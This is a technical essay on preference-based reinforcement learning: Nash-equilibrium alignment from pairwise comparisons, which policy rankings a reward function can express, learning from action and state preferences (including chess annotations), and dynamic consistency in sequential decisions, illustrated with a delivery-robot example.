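π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

We find each policy's worst win rate against any rival and choose the policy π* whose worst win rate is highest. Suppose two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. If both choose π*, neither can gain by switching, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. No policy's worst win rate can exceed one half, because every policy ties with itself. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some policy reaches one half, provided that we can mix policies.

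For the three policies in the table, the solution is to pick A, B or C with equal probability. Against A, this mixture ties when it picks A, wins 4/9 of the time when it picks B, and wins 5/9 of the time when it picks C. Counting a tie as half a win, the average is one half, and the same holds against B and C. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) call this solution a minimax winner in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Voting theorists also know this solution, and *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that Nash policies approximate what they call maximal lotteries.

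Swamy and colleagues assume that every mixture of policies has an equivalent single policy. A robot can implement one by picking a policy from the mixture at random before it sets off and following it throughout. But the robot has to remember which policy it picked, and a stationary policy may not allow that.

To find the solution, they let one policy compete with itself, which is enough because the game is symmetric. The learner samples several runs, a preference model compares each pair, and each run receives the share of comparisons it won as its reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the winning runs more likely. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, apply a related rule to language models. At each round, they aim to multiply the probability of each answer by an exponential function of its win rate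 against the current policy. Their fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B won 28.53 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo, after an adjustment for length. This tests the model against one fixed opponent, so it doesn't show whether some other policy could beat it.

Self-play has trouble with cyclic preferences. Once the learner mostly plays A, C starts to win, so the learner shifts to C, then to B and back to A. The average of all these policies approaches the equilibrium, but the latest one may keep circling. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee covers the average, and using the average may require storing many past versions of a large model. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the current policy competes with a blend of itself and a fixed reference policy. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of a modified game that penalises departures from the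 reference. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general method for turning guarantees about the average into guarantees about the latest policy.

More recent work extends this approach. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that Wu and colleagues' method uses poorly calibrated preference margins, and adjusts them according to how similar the two answers are in meaning. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* looks for the equilibrium while the model is answering rather than during training. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) considers games with more than two players, where self-play has no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

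Munos and colleagues tested their approach by comparing fourteen models that summarise text, with a larger language model as the judge. One version of Nash-MD beat all thirteen others, so no mixing was needed to find a winner. It beat a model trained on an ordinary reward function 59.8 per cent of the time. Among the other models, the reward-trained model beat a self-play model, which beat one that averages past policies, which in turn beat the reward-trained model. Each won only about 51 per cent of the time, so this cycle may be noise. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't establish that their approach is better, partly because the methods used different learned models of preference.

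### What the Nash solution gives up

A Nash policy specifies what to deploy, but it doesn't rank the other policies. A learner that has to choose one of A, B and C without mixing them still faces the cycle, because whichever it picks, another is preferred.

The solution also depends on which policies are available. C beats A, so without B the Nash policy always chooses C. Adding B back gives A and C a third of the probability each again, even though neither has changed.

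Because the method uses win rates, it also ignores the size of a loss. If nobody answers the robot's calls, the Nash policy from West always takes the bridge, which is worth a point less on average than the road. Swamy and colleagues state that when a reward function explains the preferences, the minimax winner is the optimal policy for that reward. This holds if the strength of preference between two runs equals the difference in their rewards, or if the agent can choose the best run, as a language model can when it writes a single answer. It can fail when chance helps to determine the run and the judge reports only which run is better.

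The main attraction of ranking policies for language models is diversity of answers. In a version of an example by Munos and colleagues, 30 per cent of people prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 35 per cent prefer answer 1 to answer 3, and 35 per cent prefer answer 3 to answer 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. A fitted reward model scores answer 1 slightly higher than the others, so a fully optimised policy always gives answer 1. The Nash policy gives the three answers 35, 35 and 30 per cent of the time, respectively. It changes gradually as the group sizes change, whereas the reward-based policy can switch answers suddenly.

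Munos and colleagues consider the Nash policy better aligned with a diverse population, but it gives minorities only limited protection. Liu and colleagues prove that the policy mixes answers only if no answer beats every other by a majority. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer to all the others, the Nash policy always gives that answer, whatever the other 49 per cent prefer. In Liu and colleagues' random model, an answer that beats every other becomes rare as the number of answers, n, grows. With three raters, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

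In practice, researchers usually add a penalty for departing from the reference policy μ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' probabilities. Both players pay it:

P(π ≻ π′) − τ·KL(π,μ) + τ·KL(π′,μ)

Here, τ is the weight of the penalty. The modified game has exactly one equilibrium, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) works with the same kind of game. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better options without always choosing the best. The penalty weakens the original guarantee, so a rival may now beat the new policy more than half the time, but only if it departs further from the reference than the new policy does.

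### Rankings of policies that no reward expresses

Abel and colleagues assume that a designer already has a ranking of policies, or a set of acceptable ones, and ask whether some reward function R(s,a) can express it. They consider finite environments with a fixed starting state and discount, and deterministic, stationary policies. A reward function expresses the designer's ranking if ordering the policies by expected return from the starting state gives the same ranking.

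Abel and colleagues prove that some rankings have no such reward function, and give an algorithm that finds one when it exists. The algorithm turns the ranking into linear inequalities on the rewards and checks whether they have a solution. They also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible. This doesn't measure how often the problem would arise in practice, because people don't choose their aims at random.

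In the steady-state counterexample, one of two, the agent never reaches one of two states. The designer accepts a policy that takes a certain action in that state and rejects one that differs only there. For the delivery robot, this is like accepting "take the road, and call for help if in the marsh" but rejecting "take the road, and push on if in the marsh". Both plans produce the same road delivery, worth 8, so no reward function can give them different values.

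Bowling and colleagues reply that the designer's preference violates their assumption that policies are equally good if they give every history the same probability. Pitis's irrelevance of unrealizable actions also rules it out, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge. The reply is convincing if the designer is certain that the road never leads to the marsh. If she thinks that one in a thousand trips by road ends there, calling for help is worth 0.024 points more on average, and an ordinary reward function can express her preference. She could also compare the two plans as prospects that start in the marsh.

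The entailment counterexample is harder to dismiss. Suppose that the robot travels to the customer and back, on a day when both routes are safe. The company wants it to use a different route each way, so that it inspects both. A reward function gives one number for each route out and one for each route back, with any discount included. Writing V for the value of a plan, with the outward route first, we have

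V(road, bridge) + V(bridge, road) = V(road, road) + V(bridge, bridge)

because each side adds up the same four numbers. If the two plans on the left are the best, the two on the right must be equally good, since neither can be better and the totals are the same. It doesn't help to let the acceptable plans differ in value, as long as each has to beat both unacceptable ones. The left side would then have to be larger than the right.

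Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their condition of temporal γ-indifference, under which an earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations but never reverse it. As with the wish to alternate between routes, the remedy is to add the previous route to the state. Abel and others worked out this solution in 2022. The company's wish is sensible, so the reply is best read as identifying what the state leaves out.

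Other researchers keep the state and change the form of the objective. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines, which give rewards according to a small memory of past events, can express an ordering of this kind. Formulas of temporal logic, which describe what should happen during a run, can also express it. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several reward functions used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For example, one reward could count bridge trips and another road trips, and an acceptable plan would score at least 1 on both. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra flexibility requires violating at least one of their axioms.

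The problem is harder to fix for the company that wants a predictable robot. The equation above still holds if we replace the outward and return trips with runs from West and from East, weighted by how often each occurs. But a memory of the run doesn't help this time, because a run from West never includes a trip from East. The preference violates independence, because the company wants the robot to take the same route from West, whether road or bridge, as it takes from East.

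The company could treat a week of deliveries as one long run and record the last route in the state. But if many robots share one policy and each makes a single delivery, no robot's history shows whether the policy is predictable. Win rates don't show this either, because the judge sees only one run of each policy at a time. To judge predictability, she would have to read the policy itself or watch a batch of runs from both depots.

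## States and actions: ranking situations and single choices

Judging a single action takes much less work than judging a policy. A judge can look at a robot standing at West and say that it should take the bridge, without watching a recording or reading a plan. Her answer also concerns only one decision, so the learner doesn't have to work out which of many steps she liked.

Chess annotators already give feedback on both actions and states. They mark moves with symbols ranging from "!!" for an excellent move to "??" for a blunder, and positions with other symbols ranging from a decisive advantage for White to one for Black. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) uses chess to argue that comparisons can be available when numerical values are not. Looking a short way ahead may show that one move is probably better than another, but the size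 of the gain is known only at the end of the game. The paper treats a ranking of actions as a compromise. It requires less information than a numerical value for each action, but unlike a single best action, it also lets the agent identify which alternatives are worth exploring.

If the judge takes long-term consequences into account, the answers determine a policy directly, because the agent can take the most preferred action in every state. For the delivery robot, three answers are enough: the bridge at West (9.4 against 8), the road at East (8 against 7) and calling for help in the marsh (4 against −20). With 20 states and 4 actions in each, 60 correct answers, three per state, would be enough to identify the best policy. But the judge must already know how the agent will behave later.

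### Short-term and long-term readings

Wirth and colleagues distinguish preferences about an action's immediate result from preferences about everything that follows. At West, both first steps earn a reward of 0, so a judge considering only the immediate result has no preference between the bridge and the road. Even when the judge does have a short-term preference, it applies only to one state, so we can't tell from it whether a better step now is worth a worse step later. Wirth and colleagues cite two studies of human advice, by Thomaz and Breazeal in 2006 and by Knox and Stone in 2012, which found feedback about immediate rewards difficult to use.

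Short-term rankings of states have the same problem. Suppose a robot guides tourists around a city, and the judge ranks the cathedral above the park and the park above the car park. One tour spends an hour at the cathedral and four hours in the car park. Another spends all five hours in the park. If an hour is worth 10 at the cathedral, 3 in the park and 0 in the car park, the park tour wins by 15 to 10. If an hour in the park is worth only 1, the cathedral tour wins by 10 to 5. Both sets of numbers fit the ranking, so it doesn't determine whether one visit to the best state outweighs many visits to a good one. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a method that fits a numerical cost to each state, which makes the tours comparable. But the scale of those costs has to come from the fitting method, because the ranking doesn't fix it.

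A long-term ranking avoids this problem because the value of a state already includes what comes later. But that value depends on the policy followed from then on. If the foot of the West bridge is a state, it is worth 9.4 or 7, depending on the plan for the marsh, while the start of the road is worth 8. The description leaves out the plan, so the judge has to assume one before she can rank the two states.

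Chess annotators and their readers conventionally assume competent play, since a decisive advantage is decisive only if the player who has it knows how to use it. Even so, Fürnkranz and colleagues warn that symbols for moves and symbols for positions are not interchangeable. An excellent move may be the only one that avoids immediate defeat and still leave the player in a poor position, while a bad move may miss a checkmate but leave her well ahead. Similarly, the robot's best action in the marsh is to call for help, which is worth 4, while taking the road from West is a mistake that is still worth 8.

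Even a long-term ranking of states may not determine the right action when chance is involved. Wirth and colleagues describe a rule that chooses the action most likely to lead to the most preferred next state, which requires knowing the transition probabilities. For the delivery robot, a direct arrival over the bridge (10) ranks above an arrival by road (8), and both rank above the marsh (4). Under this rule the robot takes the bridge from both depots, since the road never leads to the best result. From East, that is a mistake, because the bridge is worth 7 on average, less than the road's 8. If a road delivery were worth only 5, the ranking would be the same but the bridge would be the right choice. Making the foot of each bridge a separate state solves the problem, but then the judge has to do the averaging herself. Chess doesn't have this problem, because each move leads to exactly one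 position.

### Rewriting the answers as very short runs

Wirth and colleagues' reduction of action and state preferences to one-step trajectories hides the same assumption about later behaviour. The assumption is visible in the rule for states, where a preference for s₁ over s₂ becomes

(s₁,π\*(s₁)) ≻ (s₂,a) for every action a available in s₂

where π\* is the optimal policy. "West is better than the marsh" turns into two comparisons, in which taking the bridge from West beats both calling for help and pushing on in the marsh.

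Because the optimal policy appears on the left of the formula, the learner can't write down these comparisons until it knows the best action at West, which is part of what it is trying to learn. The judge may also have had a policy other than the optimal one in mind. For a robot that takes the bridge from West, takes the road from East and pushes on in the marsh, she prefers East, by 8 to 7. The reduction turns her answer into two claims, that taking the road from East beats taking the bridge from West and that it beats taking the road from West. The first claim is false if the robot will call for help in future. The second is false in any case, since both road deliveries are worth 8.

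The rule for actions leaves out π\* only because a one-step trajectory ends before the action's consequences begin. If the judge compared actions by their long-term consequences, she still assumed some policy for the later steps.

Fürnkranz and colleagues instead derive rankings of states from a ranking of trajectories. In their scheme, a state belongs in the top group if at least one run from it is as good as any run can be, however unlikely that run is. West and East therefore tie, because a direct bridge delivery is possible from both, even though the best plan is worth 9.4 from West and 8 from East.

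### Policy iteration with comparisons

Instead of leaving the judge to guess what the agent will do next, the learning algorithm in Fürnkranz and colleagues' paper supplies a policy and shows the results. It works as follows:

1. Start with any policy π, such as a random one, and sample some states.
2. In each sampled state, try each action several times in a simulator, following π afterwards.
3. Compare the runs for each pair of actions. If one action does reliably better, record that it is preferred in that state.
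4. Train a ranker on these records. This is a program that takes a state and orders the available actions, including in states that the algorithm did not sample.
5. Make the ranker's top choice the new policy, discard the records, and repeat until the policy stops improving or the algorithm reaches a set number of rounds.

Suppose the robot's initial policy is to push on in the marsh, and the algorithm compares the average returns of many runs.

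| State and first action | Round 1: afterwards, push on | Round 2: afterwards, call for help |
|---|---|---|
| West, bridge | 7 | 9.4 |
| West, road | 8 | 8 |
| East, bridge | −5 | 7 |
| East, road | 8 | 8 |
| Marsh, call for help | 4 | 4 |
| Marsh, push on | −20 | −20 |

After the first round, the robot takes the road from both depots and calls for help in the marsh. After the second, it switches to the bridge at West, and after the third it changes nothing. The preferred action at West has reversed although nobody's tastes have changed, so the algorithm has to discard its old records.

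In Pitis's terms, each comparison is between two prospects with the same starting state: "take action a, then follow π" and "take action a′, then follow π". The algorithm never has access to the full prospects, so it compares samples of them. Wirth and colleagues point out that an expert could judge the samples without knowing the optimal policy. This would still require enough samples to show the rare outcomes, and a simulator that can start in any chosen state.

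When no numerical rewards are available, the algorithm pairs up the runs and counts how many comparisons each action wins. The resulting win rates ignore the size of each win. In the second round, the bridge beats the road in half the comparisons between runs from East, so the algorithm finds no preference between them, even though the road is better on average.

Fürnkranz and colleagues leave open when local preferences between actions are enough to recover the best overall policy. Pitis's later theory suggests that they are enough for judges who satisfy his axioms. Because his discount is always positive, a better plan for later never makes an earlier prospect worse. Switching to preferred actions therefore can't reduce the value of any prospect, and a policy that no single switch can improve is optimal. The argument requires exact comparisons of average utility in every state, so it doesn't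 cover a method that counts wins.

### Balancing a pole and choosing a dose

In one case study, Fürnkranz and colleagues compared three learners on a standard control problem, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A policy succeeds if it balances the pole for more than 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. The first learner was a classifier, which learned from a state only when one action was significantly better than all the others. The second was a ranker with the same information. The third was a ranker that learned from every pair of actions in which one was significantly better than the other, even if neither was the best overall.

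With three forces to choose from, the classifier could use 59 per cent of the sampled states and the third learner could use 74 per cent. With nine, they could use 27 and 78 per cent. Neighbouring forces have similar effects, so a single best force becomes rare when there are many to choose from, but good forces are still easy to tell from bad ones. The highest success rates of the first two learners fell as the number of forces increased, while the third learner's stayed roughly constant. The second learner was also a ranker, so the third learner's advantage must have come from the extra comparisons.

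This experiment used numerical rewards, and a program worked out the preferences from average returns. It supports comparing pairs of actions over asking for the best one, but it doesn't test whether people can make such comparisons.

A second case study, on simulated cancer treatment, used no numerical rewards, so nobody had to assign a value to a patient's death, which an earlier study had set at −60. Each month, the agent chose one of four doses of chemotherapy. A run in which the patient survived ranked above one in which the patient died. If the patient survived in both, one run ranked above the other only if it was at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size, and better on at least one. Many pairs were therefore incomparable, and the algorithm learned nothing from them. On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate than any fixed dose or a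 random one. As before, a program made the comparisons rather than doctors.

### Learning from annotated chess games

Chess annotations are comparisons made by people. In 2012, Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, searched a commercial database for positions in which annotators had marked more than one move. If one move was marked as interesting and another as a blunder, the researchers recorded a preference for the first. The database's 86,767 annotated games yielded 190,143 usable preferences.

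A chess engine needs scores for positions, so Wirth and Fürnkranz next turned preferences between moves into preferences between positions. They played each move, then used a search to continue play to a depth of seven and on until the position was quiet. Comparing the positions immediately after the moves would be misleading, because a player in the middle of an exchange may be a piece down for only one turn. If the annotator had suggested a whole sequence of moves, they played that sequence before starting the search, so the continuation policy came partly from the annotator and partly from the search.

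They then used the preferences to set the weights of 16 features in an existing engine called Cuckoo. These features included the difference in material and the safety of the king. In tournaments, engines trained on more preferences generally played better. All the same, they remained well below the original Cuckoo, which had a rating of 2966, though clearly above a version with random weights, which had a rating of 2332. (On this scale, a player who is 100 points ahead can expect to win about five games in eight.)

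The annotations therefore contained useful information, but the method didn't produce a better chess program. Cuckoo's original weights agreed with 66 per cent of the annotators' preferences and the learned weights with 65 per cent, even though the two differed greatly in playing strength. This suggests that agreement with experts about single moves is a poor measure of how well an engine evaluates positions. Wirth and Fürnkranz left out the annotators' symbols for positions, mainly to keep the first study simple, so their data only compared positions reached from the same earlier position.

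### Comparisons at every step

Both approaches assume that preferences stay fixed while the learner collects answers. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* drops that assumption. Its main example is a recommendation page that shows a user two items and records which one she clicks. The pair shown can also affect what she looks at next.

The model divides time into episodes. Before the first episode, an adversary fixes how likely each option is to beat each other option, in every state and every episode. The adversary can make the preferences cyclic or change them completely between episodes, but can't react to what the learner does. In each state it reaches, the learner offers a pair of options, observes which one wins, and moves on.

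| | Comparing trajectories | Comparing options in each state |
|---|---|---|
| The learner chooses | One action in each state | A pair of options in each state |
| The judge compares | Two runs | The two options on offer |
| The learner receives | One answer for each pair of runs | One answer at each step |
| The next state depends on | The action | Possibly both options |

The judge's answers are short-term, so the model adds them up across states using the Borda score, the probability that an option beats another drawn at random from those available in the same state. The loss at each step is the average probability that the two options on offer would lose to a random opponent, and the learner tries to keep the total loss low. To estimate the scores, the learner sometimes has to offer random pairs, which can move it to a worse state. The paper proves that this side effect slows learning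 in the worst case.

Borda scores provide the common scale that a short-term ranking lacks, but they measure how options compare within a state, not how good the state is. Suppose a judge always prefers calling for help to pushing on in the marsh, and is indifferent between the bridge and the road at a depot. Each option is compared with a random option, which may be itself, and that counts as a tie. Calling for help then scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, so offering it as both options gives a loss of 0.25. At the depot, both routes score 0.5, so any pair gives a loss of 0.5. A learner that minimises this loss therefore favours the marsh over the depot, because pushing on is such a terrible alternative that it raises the score of calling for help.

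## Dynamic consistency: whether a ranking of plans still holds later

A robot that chooses a plan at the depot has to carry it out later, when its situation has changed. If its ranking of the remaining options has also changed, it may drop the plan halfway and end up with a result it would not have chosen at the start. Dynamic consistency is meant to rule this out, but the exact condition depends on what the preferences rank.

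### Before and after an action

For prospects, Pitis compares plans that begin with the same action a from the same state s:

(s,aΠ) ≻ (s,aΩ) if and only if (T(s,a),Π) ≻ (T(s,a),Ω)

Here T(s,a) is the lottery over next states. On the left, the agent has not acted yet. On the right, it has acted, but nobody knows the result.

Suppose the robot is about to take the bridge from East, and the company has two manuals for what to do on arrival. Manual A is 3 points better than manual B at the customer's door and 2 points worse in the marsh. The robot is equally likely to end up in either place, so before it sets off, A is better by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 points on average. A is still better while the robot is on the bridge. If the robot then reaches the marsh, B becomes better, which Pitis's condition allows.

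The gap is less serious than it looks because a robot that knows where it is can follow A at the customer's door and B in the marsh, and this combined plan beats A by a point when judged from the start. Under expected utility, two plans that differ only in the marsh keep the same ranking when the robot arrives there, because the probability of the marsh only scales the difference between them. The best plan therefore stays best wherever the robot ends up. This conclusion needs independence as well as dynamic consistency.

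For trajectories, the counterpart is memorylessness, under which putting the same transition in front of two lotteries does not change their ranking. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh compare it to stationarity, which the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed in 1960 and under which changing a shared opening does not affect how two outcomes compare. The transition includes the state that the agent reached, so its multiplier can depend on that state. Suppose the multiplier is 1 for arriving at the customer and 2 for arriving in the marsh. Before the robot sets off, manual A is now worse than B, because 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 × 2 = −0.5. But if the judge considers only the future while the robot is on the bridge, A is better by 0.5 points. These preferences satisfy memorylessness but violate Pitis's condition, under which the discount γ(s,a) does not depend on where the robot arrives. The conflict matters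 only if the robot has to use the same manual in both places, for example because it can't tell where it is.

For judges who satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, memorylessness is equivalent to the temporal γ-indifference of Bowling and colleagues, with any positive γ(t). Memorylessness gives u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A), so u(t·A) − γ(t)·u(A) is the same number for every lottery A, which means that

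u(t·A) + γ(t)·u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)·u(A)

Dividing both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives the expected utilities of the two gambles in the definition of γ-indifference. This step assumes expected utility, so the equivalence can fail for a judge who violates independence.

In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues also define sequential consistency, which requires the judge to rank the continuations of a history the same way whether that history is certain or only one of several possibilities. Unlike memorylessness, it keeps the history in the description, and it follows from independence alone.

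| Condition | What it ranks | What changes between the two rankings | The past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis's dynamic consistency | Prospects | The agent takes an action, and the result is still unknown | Dropped, unless the state records it |
| Memorylessness | Lotteries over trajectories | A completed transition disappears from the front of every run | Dropped, unless the state records it |
| Sequential consistency | Lotteries over trajectories | A possible history becomes certain | Kept |

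None of these conditions makes sense for policies alone. The ranking of policies depends on where the agent is, so it can reverse between East and the marsh even if the judge hasn't changed her mind. To test whether a judge is consistent, we have to fix the current state and give both policies the same first action, and then we are comparing prospects.

A ranking of bare states, such as "west is better than the marsh", has the opposite gap because it contains no plan that the robot could keep or abandon. Adding a continuation to each state supplies the plan, and the result is again a ranking of prospects. The same is true of a ranking of actions.

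### Can a discount exceed 1?

In Pitis's theory, the discount γ(s,a) can be greater than 1 at some steps. Richard Meyer in 1976 and the economist Larry Epstein in 1983 derived the same formula for value but concluded that the discount cannot exceed 1. Pitis attributes the disagreement to what preferences rank in each theory.

Meyer and Epstein begin with utilities for whole trajectories, including endless ones. They assume that these utilities stay within some bound, that the judge has preferences over arbitrary trajectories, and that at least one trajectory τ has a utility other than 0. Suppose some step (s,a) has a discount γ greater than 1. The argument, as Pitis reports it, is as follows:

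1. Repeating the step forever is itself a trajectory. If the step had a reward R other than 0, the total would be R + γR + γ²R + …, which has no finite value. So R must be 0.
2. Putting the step in front of τ once gives a utility of γ·U(τ), and doing so n times gives γⁿ·U(τ).
3. As n grows, this exceeds any bound, which contradicts the assumption that utilities are bounded.

A shorter version doesn't need R to be 0. Each repetition multiplies the difference in utility between two trajectories by the discount γ. If γ is 1.2, a difference of one point grows to more than 100 points after 26 repetitions.

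When prospects are the basic objects, a trajectory has no utility of its own. We can give it one by adding up the discounted rewards along it, but that sum may not be finite. Only prospects need finite utilities, and a prospect's utility is an average over trajectories.

Pitis illustrates this by changing the Cliff Example. An agent that tries to stay on the high path now trips half the time and slides down to the middle path, where its best plan is worth 80. Each attempt to stay up has a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2. If X is the value of always trying to stay up, then

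X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5·X + 0.5 × 80)

which gives X = 182.5. The agent has only a one-half chance of making another attempt, so the weight on that attempt is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. A run that stayed up forever would collect infinite reward, but its probability is 0.

Pitis also argues that Meyer and Epstein's proof would fail even if we required every plausible trajectory to have a bounded utility, because repeating a step forever may be impossible, as in his chess example. This argument doesn't defend the cliff example, where arbitrarily long runs are possible and longer runs are worth more, without limit. For instance, a run in which the agent trips on its 20th attempt has a probability of about one in a million and is worth about 7,700 points. Anyone who requires possible runs to have bounded utilities must therefore reject the cliff example, but can still accept a discount above 1 for a step that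 the agent can't keep repeating, such as loading five parcels instead of one.

Ranking prospects also makes the permitted discount depend on the environment. If the agent trips only one time in ten, the weight on the next attempt is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the plan no longer has a finite value. The value is finite only if the chance of tripping is greater than 1/6. If the agent never trips, horizon continuity requires a discount below 1, as long as the plans available on the high path differ in value. This dependence is awkward for anyone who, like Bowling and colleagues, wants to state a goal before learning how the environment works.

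Ranking trajectories doesn't by itself produce Meyer and Epstein's limit. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rank finite trajectories without requiring bounded utilities, and they allow any positive multiplier. Bowling and colleagues cap the discount at 1, but they include the cap in their condition instead of deriving it.

### When the news arrives

Pitis compares prospects to the "temporal lotteries" that the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced in 1978. A temporal lottery specifies the probabilities of the final results, as an ordinary lottery does, and also when people learn the result. Suppose a company could find out either today or tomorrow whether a customer will renew a contract, and can't do anything about it either way. The possible results and their probabilities are the same in both cases, but the temporal lotteries differ, and Kreps and Porteus's theory allows the company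 to prefer one.

It does so by making the value of today's position a curved function of tomorrow's expected value. Suppose renewal is worth 10 tomorrow, losing the contract is worth 0, and the two are equally likely. If today's value is the square of tomorrow's expected value, hearing the news today is worth either 100 or 0, which averages 50. Waiting until tomorrow is worth only 5² = 25. With a square root instead, the company would prefer to wait.

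Pitis's relation between present and future value is linear, so it cannot represent a preference about when to hear the result. Hearing today is worth ½ × (R + 10γ) + ½ × (R + 0γ), which equals R + 5γ, the value of hearing tomorrow. His proof depends on treating a plan that will toss a coin tomorrow as a lottery, held today, over plans without a toss. Anyone who cares about the timing of the toss would reject that step. Pitis's 2026 theory of base prospects states dynamic consistency only for deterministic plans, so on a literal reading it would allow a nonlinear relation.

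An agent with a straight-line relation can still prefer to get news early because the news is useful. If the robot at East could learn in advance whether the bridge leads to the customer or to the marsh, it would take the bridge in the first case and the road in the second. Its expected return would rise from 8 to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9.

A designer can also represent a dislike of suspense by recording in the state that the agent is waiting for news and giving that state a negative reward. But R(s,a) can't depend on the plan that follows, so the penalty for waiting would be the same whether the news concerned one parcel or the company's survival, unless the state also recorded the stakes.

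### The Procrastinator's Peril

Dynamic consistency can fail for a combination of aims even when each aim satisfies it. Pitis (2023) gives an example he calls the Procrastinator's Peril. Every day, an agent chooses between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the agent discounts future play by a factor of 0.5 a day. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the discounted values of its work and play.

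| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the next day the agent faces the same options with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

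The agent changes its mind because it discounts play more steeply than work. Today, it values tomorrow's play at 0.25 and tomorrow's work at 0.27. When tomorrow comes, the values are 0.5 and 0.3. Memorylessness therefore fails for trajectories. Working every day is worse than playing once and then working (3.00 against 3.20), but if we add a day of play before both, the first becomes better (3.20 against 3.18). Sequential consistency still holds if the agent keeps ranking whole runs by their value as judged on the first day, because the description of each run then still includes the day of play.

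Pitis proves that the problem is general. If there are three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, no method of combining several objectives into an aggregate preference over prospects can meet all of the following conditions. The aggregate and each objective must satisfy dynamic consistency and von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The aggregate must be indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is, which is called Pareto indifference. The method must work for any set of objectives, and every objective must have some influence on the aggregate.

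The proof uses a theorem by John Harsanyi, which implies that the aggregate value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ plus a constant, with the same weights in every state. If two plans are equally good for objective 1 after some action but differ by d for objective 2, their aggregate values after the action differ by w₂d. Before the action, the difference for objective 2 is γ₂d, so the aggregate difference is w₂γ₂d. But the aggregate has its own discount γ, so this difference must also equal γw₂d, which means γ = γ₂. Repeating the argument with the objectives swapped gives γ = γ₁, so the two objectives must have the same discount. The objectives in the Peril don't meet this condition because their discounts are 0.5 and 0.9.

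Pareto indifference is a mild requirement, which Pitis chose over stronger versions so that the aggregate could go against a sociopath's preference when everyone else is indifferent. Harsanyi's theorem is easier to question because it assumes that all the objectives use the same probabilities. Pitis also leaves open whether there is an objectively correct discount that should replace people's own. Such a replacement would remove the conflict.

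His solution is to let the weights change over time. After each action, the agent multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's discount. In the Peril, both weights start at 1. After a day, they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so a second day of play is worth 0.25 and a day of work is worth 0.27. The agent now works, as it planned to. Recording the weights adds only one number per objective to the state, whereas recording the full history could make the number of states grow exponentially. With the weights in the state, the aggregate satisfies all the axioms, but its preferences over the original states are no longer Markov, because they depend on how many days have passed.

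Pitis doubts that full consistency of this kind is desirable, because the preferences held at the start would then determine all later choices. He argues that if the agent serves people over a long period, "our current generation should not be stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors".

He therefore proposes "historical discounting", in which more recent weights gradually replace the original ones. He tests it on a version of the Peril in which the agent slowly comes to value occasional play. If the agent follows only the current day's preferences, it plays for the first five days, and the result is worth 2.635 by the first day's preferences. With slow historical discounting, it plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day, for a value of 3.198. Full consistency would yield 3.200. The difference is so small because the first day's preferences give the distant future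 very little weight.

### A plan abandoned after good luck

Bowling and colleagues describe another case in which an agent drops its best plan, this time because it dislikes risk. The agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the first reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent scores each plan by its average total reward minus three times the variance of that total.

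| Plan for the second reward | Possible totals | Average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opposite of the first | 1 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always take 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Take the same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The best plan is to choose a second reward that is the opposite of the first. But if the first reward is 1, the agent then has a choice between a certain total of 1 and a certain total of 2, so it takes 1 again. It also takes 1 after a 0, so it ends up following a plan that scores only 0.75. At the start, it would give up as much as 0.25 points for a device that forced it to keep to the original plan.

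Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of temporal γ-indifference, and that condition does fail. Let t be a first reward of 1, A a sure 1 and B a sure 0. With γ(t) = 1, the condition requires the agent to be indifferent between an even chance of 2 or 0, which scores −2, and a certain total of 1, which scores 1. Setting γ(t) to about 0.08 would satisfy the condition for this A and B, but not for some other pairs, such as two lotteries with the same average and different variances.

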